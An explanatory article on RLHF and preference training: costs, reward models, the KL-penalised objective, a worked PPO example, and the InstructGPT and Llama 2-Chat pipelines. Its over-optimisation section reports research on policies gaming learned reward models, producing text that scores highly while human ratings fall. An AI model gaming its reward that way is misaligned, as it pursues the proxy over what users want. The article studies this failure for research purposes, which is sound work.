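# RLHF and preference optimisation: what the alignment stages after pretraining require and what they cost

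## The training stages of a language model and how their cost is counted

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and the result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. A preference stage follows, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

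These later stages have a reputation for being expensive. In his textbook, the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert recalls that doubts about RLHF lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Whether the stages are affordable depends on which costs one counts and who is paying.

### One prompt through the stages

In 2022, OpenAI used the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" to show what post-training changes. GPT-3, a base model, gave no explanation and continued with similar prompts about gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a line could well come from a list of exercises. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is low for likely text, whether or not that text is helpful.

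A base model often has the knowledge to answer a question but lacks the habit of answering. Lambert gives a newer example in the RLHF Book. Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush, then continues with stray web text, including a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

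For SFT, somebody writes a good answer to the moon prompt, say two plain sentences about astronauts who flew there in a rocket, walked around and came home. (Today a stronger model often writes it.) The model then trains on prompt and answer together, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the answer counts:

SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

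Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the example answer, y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the answer tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. Each update makes the example answer a little more likely, token by token. The updates are smaller than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. After enough examples, the model responds to the moon prompt with an explanation instead of more prompts.

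In the preference stage, the model produces several answers to the prompt and a labeller compares them. The lecture slides *Instruction Finetuning and Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for LLM* show two such answers. One begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The other begins "The Moon is a natural satellite of the Earth" and goes on to give its rank by size in the solar system. The second is fluent and accurate but does not help a child who asked about the landing, so a labeller would presumably mark the first as chosen and the second as rejected. A prompt with two answers marked this way is called a preference pair.

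The order of the training stages has grown more complicated. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the change from the 2022 InstructGPT recipe, which ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning, to 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. SFT still comes before the preference stage in nearly all of them.

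### What a comparison can teach

Developers do not simply collect more example answers, partly for practical reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate.

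SFT and preference training also differ in their training signal. SFT raises the probability of the answers in its training data. The encyclopaedic answer about the Moon isn't among them, so SFT lowers its probability only indirectly. A preference pair includes that answer and marks it as the worse one. The pair also compares whole answers, which matters here because every sentence in the encyclopaedic answer is fine, and a reader can see the fault only by comparing the whole answer with the question.

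In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rate the output of models from each stage. From worst to best, the ranking was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the SFT models, and the models with preference training. However, the preference-trained models had also received more labelled data and more computation than the SFT models, so the ranking does not show how much the SFT models would have improved if the same money had been spent on extra example answers.

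The answers being compared are often on-policy, meaning that the model in training, or a close predecessor, generated them. The RLHF Book describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) that separated the effect of on-policy training from the effect of pushing the model away from bad answers. Training on the model's own outputs accounted for the whole advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT in retaining earlier skills, and the push away from bad answers had no discernible effect. Retention is narrower than answer quality, so rejected answers may still be what teaches a model to suit its reader. But a team that buys labels on another model's answers may lose part of the benefit of on-policy training.

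To learn from pairs, developers need to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength p and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as eʳ, where r is a score called the reward, gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

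If the child-friendly answer has a reward of 1.2 and the encyclopaedic one 0.2, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces this single number. Its loss on each pair is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the moon example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller picked the second, so training changes the reward model more when the labeller picks the answer with the lower score.

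Human choices are noisy. The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would pick the favoured answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and some disagreements are differences of taste rather than mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish between the two, so opposite preferences in two groups of labellers average out to a small difference in reward. The "chosen" answer is the one the labeller judged better of the two shown, and it may still be incorrect.

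### The objective that RLHF and DPO share

Once there is a reward, the obvious next step is to train the model to produce answers that score highly. Done without restraint, this goes wrong. The reward model is an approximation, and a language model under enough pressure drifts into text that scores well and reads badly, such as repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or tidy reasoning that leads to absurd results. The standard objective therefore includes a brake:

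maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π now stands for the policy, which is the language model in training, treated as a rule for choosing the next token. As before, x is a prompt and y an answer, here one generated by the policy. E is the average over many prompts and answers, and r(x, y) is the reward. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two are identical. Averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from the policy gives an estimate of it. Developers choose the number β, which sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

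The effect of β can be seen in the best possible policy under this objective, which Lambert derives in the RLHF Book. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the two moon answers are the only ones possible, the reference model gives them equal probability, and their rewards are 1.2 and 0.2. The best policy then gives the child-friendly answer 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A small β turns a modest difference in reward into a near-certainty, which is dangerous if the difference is an artefact of noisy labels.

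The InstructGPT pipeline trained a reward model and then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can also replace the learned reward with a verifiable one, which checks the final answer, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model.

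### Four kinds of cost

Labels are the judgements themselves, and their price depends heavily on who makes them. Lambert says a smaller contract for human preference data costs roughly $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Many newer teams use a language model's judgements instead.

GPU memory is the number of gigabytes that the graphics processors must hold at one time. A training run that needs more memory than is available stops with an error, no matter how much time is allowed for it. One GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour, so a job of 1,000 GPU-hours takes about five days on eight processors or about six weeks on one, provided that it fits in memory.

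The skilled work of finding settings and evaluating the results is the hardest cost to quantify. Teams commonly try several learning rates, repeat runs with different random seeds and pick the version that does best on a set of held-out tests. People must choose those tests, read the outputs and notice when a model gets worse even though its score rises. The GPU-hours published for a final run leave out most of this work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites the research group's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. That estimate covers the whole company, so it can only suggest the proportion for post-training.

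### The memory rule

A model takes up far more memory in training than in use. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on splitting training across processors, itemised the difference for the most common set-up, the Adam optimiser in mixed precision. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients (the direction in which each parameter should move) into parameter changes. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Mixed precision means that the heavy computation uses 16-bit numbers for speed, while the optimiser keeps 32-bit copies so that small updates are not lost to rounding. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the memory count is as follows.

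| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient (momentum), 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient (variance), 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total for a model in training | 16 | 112 GB |
| Frozen copy, 16-bit weights only | 2 | 14 GB |

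SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB of memory before it processes any examples, more than one 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold. A frozen model, such as the reference model in the objective above, needs an eighth as much because it has no gradients or optimiser state.

The 16-byte rule is still current. *SlideDP* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with several GPUs, uses the same breakdown. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reaches 16 bytes, but from a slightly different breakdown, with 32-bit gradients and no separate entry for 16-bit weights.

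Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the processor stores on the forward pass through the model and reuses on the backward pass. They grow with the length of the text and the number of examples handled at once, so they can't be estimated at a fixed amount per parameter. For GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated 24 GB by the rule plus about 60 GB of activations for a batch of 32 texts of roughly a thousand tokens each. Recomputing most activations instead of storing them cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation. More recently, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured a peak of 175 GiB (188 GB) while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The rule gives 128 GB, which leaves about 60 GB for activations and other overhead.

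The same team cut the standard 16 bytes per parameter to 7, with no measurable loss of quality, by using compressed optimiser states and 16-bit gradients. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 49 GB. The measured peak memory for the Llama model fell to 113 GiB, still too much for a single 80 GB card in that configuration. Teams with several GPUs can instead divide the standard 112 GB among them, which comes to 14 GB each on a machine with eight.

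### What "secondary stage" means

The stages after pretraining were once very small compared with pretraining itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the compute and data for InstructGPT's training procedure at less than 2% of what pretraining had used. The share was larger for DeepSeek-R1, for which the RLHF Book gives 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model.

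At the largest companies, the balance between pretraining and post-training has since reversed. Lambert (2026), in the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining falls from 67% of their compute at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The exact numbers are uncertain because the later quarters are projections and the companies do not publish such figures, but the direction fits other evidence. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and achieved 18 months of improvement through post-training alone. These stages can now safely be called secondary only in the sense that they need a finished base model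 to start from.

For most teams, the total cost of post-training matters more than its ratio to the cost of pretraining. A university group or small company that downloads a base model pays nothing for pretraining, so post-training is its entire bill. DeepSeek's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth of its pretraining run. The same work would take a little over two years on a single server with eight GPUs, leaving aside whether so large a model would fit.

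## InstructGPT: the three-stage pipeline with PPO

OpenAI's 2022 pipeline for InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods are easiest to understand as versions of it with parts removed. DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes the critic, a model that PPO trains alongside the policy.

### Experiments before InstructGPT

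Learning from comparisons started with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a reward model to predict the choices and an agent to score well on the reward model. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated tasks, mostly robotics. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although nobody had a formula for scoring one. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labels at the US minimum wage.

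The team had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four texts, so they could read a prompt once and compare several answers. 5,000 choices were enough to change the model's style, for example to make its descriptions more vivid, and people preferred the trained model's text 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 choices, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the copied summaries, possibly because they are quick to check for accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers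 agreed with the labellers on only 46% of the four-way choices, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more work into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, which reached 77% on two-way choices. They used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples. The labels took thousands of hours of work, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter version took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on an eight-GPU server, so the project cost far more than the $61 Atari run.

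### Prompts and labellers

Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed, rather than to a single task. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that included ranking answers and writing replies to sensitive prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models.

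| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | Work for labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Labellers had to write most of the SFT prompts themselves because customers seldom gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The PPO prompts needed no labels because the reward model scored the answers. PPO training went through the prompts about eight times and generated some 256,000 answers, far more than 40 people could have judged.

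The SFT models trained for 16 passes over the data. Their loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used the reward model to choose the best SFT version. They started PPO from a model given a shorter SFT of two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

### Training the reward model

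A labeller who ranks K answers from best to worst implicitly compares every pair, which gives K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Ranking four answers A, B, C and D gives six comparisons: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Ranking nine gives 36. With four to nine answers per prompt, 33,207 prompts could yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs, before the team dropped any ties.

These pairs are worth less than the same number of separate judgements. Each answer appears in K−1 of them, and one labeller's taste affects them all. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass, meaning that it fitted the peculiarities of the training pairs and did worse on new ones. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

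loss for one prompt = − (1 / [K(K−1)/2]) · Σ log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The sum runs over all pairs from the prompt. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Grouping the pairs by prompt also saves computation, since the model processes each of nine answers once instead of handling 36 pairs separately.

In a test with five groups of labellers, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate.

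The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but the reward model had only 6 billion. A reward model of 175 billion could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. That instability was also a problem for the critic in PPO, which starts as a copy of the reward model. A larger critic would also require far more computing resources. By the 16-byte rule, a critic of 175 billion parameters would need 2.8 terabytes of memory in training, compared with 96 gigabytes for one of 6 billion. In early experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally good policies, so the team used it for policies of every size.

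### One round of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which works in rounds. Each round collects data with the current policy, estimates how good each action was, and updates the policy and the critic on that data (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). For a language model, an action is the choice of one token. InstructGPT's training ran for about 500 rounds of 512 answers each.

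At the start of each round, the policy generates one answer y, called a rollout, for each prompt x. The program stores the probability the policy assigned to each token in the rollout. The reward model then gives each complete answer a single score, r(x, y).

Next, the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. The reward for token t is

Rₜ = −β · log [π_old(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

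Here π_old is the policy that generated the answer and π_ref is the frozen reference model. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, which the formula omits for brevity. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.

Suppose an answer has three tokens and a reward-model score of 1.2. The policy gives each token a probability of 0.40, and the reference model gives each 0.24. The natural logarithm of 0.40/0.24 is 0.51, which is multiplied by the KL coefficient of 0.02 to give a penalty of about 0.01 per token. The score is added only at the last token, so the three rewards are −0.01, −0.01 and 1.19.

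Almost all of the reward arrives at the end, and the algorithm has to work out which tokens earned it. This is the critic's job. Before each token, the critic predicts the total reward still to come, written Vₜ. If the reward plus the next prediction is higher than the current prediction, the token made things better than expected:

δₜ = Rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

With predictions of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 before the three tokens, and 0 after the last, the values of δ are 0.19, −0.11 and 0.39. The second value is negative because the critic's prediction fell after that token. The drop may reflect a wrong prediction rather than a bad token, since the answer ended better than the critic predicted.

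Generalised advantage estimation balances the two readings. The advantage of a token is its own δ plus a shrinking share of all the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, which may be inaccurate. At 1, it relies on how this particular answer turned out, which depends partly on chance. With the common choice of 0.95, the advantages in the example are 0.44, 0.26 and 0.39. The second token now has a positive advantage, though the smallest of the three. (In other applications, the formula also discounts later rewards, but Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount.)

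The last step is the clipped update. Training should raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of tokens with negative ones. The danger is that a large update changes the policy so much that advantages measured on the old policy no longer apply. PPO therefore compares the token's new probability with its old one and maximises the average of

min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Âₜ ), where ρₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

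The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer end of the range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. The table applies the rule to the example's first token, which had an old probability of 0.40, and shows what would happen if its advantage were negative.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio ρ | ρ × advantage | Clipped ρ × advantage | Effect on the next update |
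|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 0.506 | 0.506 | Keeps raising the probability |
| 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.572 | 0.528 | No further push |
| −0.44 | 0.28 | 0.70 | −0.308 | −0.352 | No further push |
| −0.44 | 0.52 | 1.30 | −0.572 | −0.528 | Lowers the probability |

In the second row, the minimum is the clipped value, 0.528. This value stays the same once the token's probability passes 0.48, so the gradient for the token is zero. In the last row, an update has made a bad token more likely, and clipping alone would give no gradient to correct it. The formula takes a minimum to avoid this problem. Here the minimum is the unclipped value, −0.572, which provides a gradient that lowers the token's probability.

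Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it was at the start of each round, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the SFT model over the whole run. Each InstructGPT round used 512 answers, split into eight groups of 64, with one policy update per group. Clipping has no effect on the first update of a round, because the new and old policies are still identical and every ratio is 1.

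The critic trains in the same round, minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The program then discards the answers and generates new ones. Much of PPO's compute and memory use comes from this repeated generation and from the number of models. PPO needs much more memory than SFT because it trains both the policy and the critic, and the reference model and reward model must also be available. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from PPO's objective, although it looks for an alternative to clipping.

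### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy can safely optimise against a reward model by training summarisation policies with a range of KL penalties and having labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the labellers' ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually, higher predicted scores corresponded to lower human ratings.

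Human labels are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and ran PPO against each of them while tracking the gold score. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

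R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each set of runs. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.4 for illustration, the peak comes at d = 4.5, a KL of about 20, with a gold score of 1.8. At a KL of 100, the gold score is down to 0.8, although the policy has moved five times as far by that measure.

The score from the smaller reward model, which the policy was maximising, kept rising, and at high KL it grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same relation in their 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The square root appears because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about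 four times the KL.

Larger reward models delayed the peak, mainly by making b smaller. More data also improved gold scores, but reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing. A larger policy didn't over-optimise faster, as runs with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

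In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the run early and gave no better gold score at a given KL. But Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best ratings near 0.01 or 0.02. The results may be compatible, because a penalty prevents a run of fixed length from going past the peak, and stopping earlier might do the same. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could depend heavily on the PPO settings. Their gold judge was also a fixed model, so the exact constants don't carry over to human raters.

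Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simpler quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats KL and preference data as two separate budgets, because earlier studies mostly took the reward model as given and didn't examine how much divergence its training data could support.

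### What improved and what got worse

Labellers compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 without those examples and 71% with them. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the input, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

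Prompts written for InstructGPT could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, with similar results. Labellers who had produced no training data also had similar preferences. However, a model whose answers people prefer can still have less general ability. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a text, the small InstructGPT model scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. InstructGPT also tended to go along with false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model offered several theories.

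Preference training made some abilities worse, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
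| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

PPO accounts for most of the decline in scores on SQuADv2 and translation, while nearly all of the decline on DROP occurred during SFT. With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model matched GPT-3 on DROP (35.9 against 35.3), which suggests that part of the apparent decline came from the form of the model's answers rather than a reduced ability to find them.

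The last column shows the remedy, PPO-ptx, which is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. It adds ordinary pretraining to the reinforcement learning:

maximise (reward − KL penalty) + γ · E[log π(pretraining text)]

Each update adds the gradient from the PPO answers to a gradient from a sample of GPT-3's pretraining text, with the second multiplied by γ = 27.8. This trains the policy on next-token prediction as well as on the reward model's scores. The method, called PPO-ptx, recovered much of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little change in the labellers' preferences. It did little to improve results on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples.

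Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not remove the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, even when Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. It also sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty is computed only on answers to the PPO prompts, so it does little to protect behaviour on other kinds of text.

PPO-ptx used eight pretraining examples for every PPO answer, which doubled the training time. Using 32 pretraining examples per answer looked better in preliminary tests but made training several times longer. The method also requires the pretraining data, which a team that downloads a base model often can't get.

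In later work, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, studied the tax under DPO rather than PPO and found that it varied with the choice of preference pairs. They sorted pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured one of the two answers. Training on the group with the weakest prior leaning lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 0.08 points, while training on a group with a much stronger leaning lowered it by 0.84. Preference accuracy rose by 3.33 points in both cases. Pairs with large differences in length also tended to cause more forgetting, although the pattern was less regular. These losses can't be compared directly with the 20 points that InstructGPT lost on SQuADv2 under PPO, because they are averages over other benchmarks and other models.

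Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning retains earlier skills better than SFT, but InstructGPT lost more performance in PPO than in SFT on two of the four benchmarks above. The alignment tax therefore seems to depend on a run's data and settings, so a team has to measure it for its own model.

### The compute figures and what they omit

Ouyang and colleagues reported compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at 10¹⁵ calculations per second. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, which together came to 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

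PPO took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3, mainly because it involved far less text. It generated about 256,000 answers of up to 1,000 tokens each, or at most about 256 million tokens, while GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion. A large part of PPO's 60 petaflop/s-days went to training on pretraining text, which was added to avoid the alignment tax.

Given these figures, the team could reasonably call alignment cheap. Labellers preferred a small model with post-training to one over 100 times its size without it, so more post-training was a better investment than a larger model for the tasks of OpenAI's customers. But the team was comparing alignment with one of the most expensive training runs of its time. The PPO-ptx run alone would take 400 days, or 9,600 GPU-hours, on a processor sustaining 0.15 petaflop/s, about half the rated maximum of an Nvidia A100.

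The 1.8% also covers only two final runs. It excludes trials of up to seven learning rates for SFT, five batch sizes and four minibatch sizes, as well as tests of the KL coefficient and the amount of pretraining text. Without the pretraining mix, every PPO run on the smaller models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the team had the resources to try only two learning rates. Many of these choices were based on human ratings of the resulting models, so tuning used labelling time as well as compute.

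The preprint states that data collection and compute, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. It gives no amounts, and the conference version omits the sentence. Neither version gives a figure for staff time. However, the paper has 20 authors, and researchers screened the labellers, wrote their instructions and answered their questions throughout the project.

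The labels are the hardest part to price. If ranking the answers to one prompt took ten minutes, the reward model's training prompts would have taken about 5,500 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work for all 40 contractors. Writing almost 13,000 example answers and rating the finished models would have taken more time. In the checklist attached to the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues confirm that they report neither the hourly wage nor the total they paid.

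## Llama 2-Chat: buying human comparisons

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, is a family of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained with SFT and then RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, reports 1,418,091 human comparisons. That is more than InstructGPT's rankings would have yielded even if labellers had ranked nine answers to every prompt. At release, Meta published the number of comparisons it collected each week but, like OpenAI, did not publish what it paid for labels. People who had bought similar data could estimate the bill from the weekly numbers.

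### Collecting the comparisons

Meta's team first bought example answers for SFT and stopped at 27,540. They had checked 180 of the human-written answers against samples from their SFT model and found that the samples were often just as good, so they moved the labelling effort to comparisons.

Candidates for the labelling work had to pass four tests. One took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In another, candidates judged answers to 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's staff on more than 26.

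For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers and picked the better one. The answers came from two versions of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness to make them more varied. The labeller also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Many comparisons came late in a conversation, and conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

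Labellers judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and also recorded which answers were safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons, so even the "chosen" answer in those pairs was unsafe.

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding labellers and the existing ones became faster. The first seven batches made up only 20% of the total.

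### Two reward models

A detailed answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is helpful but unsafe, so combining both qualities in one score means trading one off against the other. Meta therefore trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each did better than the other on its own kind of data.

Meta also used the labellers' grades. It subtracted a margin m from the difference in reward before computing the usual loss:

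loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 for pairs rated "significantly better" and fell in steps to 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". With a reward difference of 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%. A larger margin helped on clear pairs but made the model slightly worse on the closest ones.

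The table shows how often the final reward models picked the same answer as the labeller, each on its own kind of test data.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Close pairs pull the overall accuracy down to only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta's team argue that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for the finished model.

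Meta also trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy generally rose with more data and larger models, and it had not levelled off at 1.4 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models need about 2,000 comparisons to clearly beat chance, so the useful range runs from a few thousand labels to well over a million. Meta's results don't show whether the last few hundred thousand were worth the cost.

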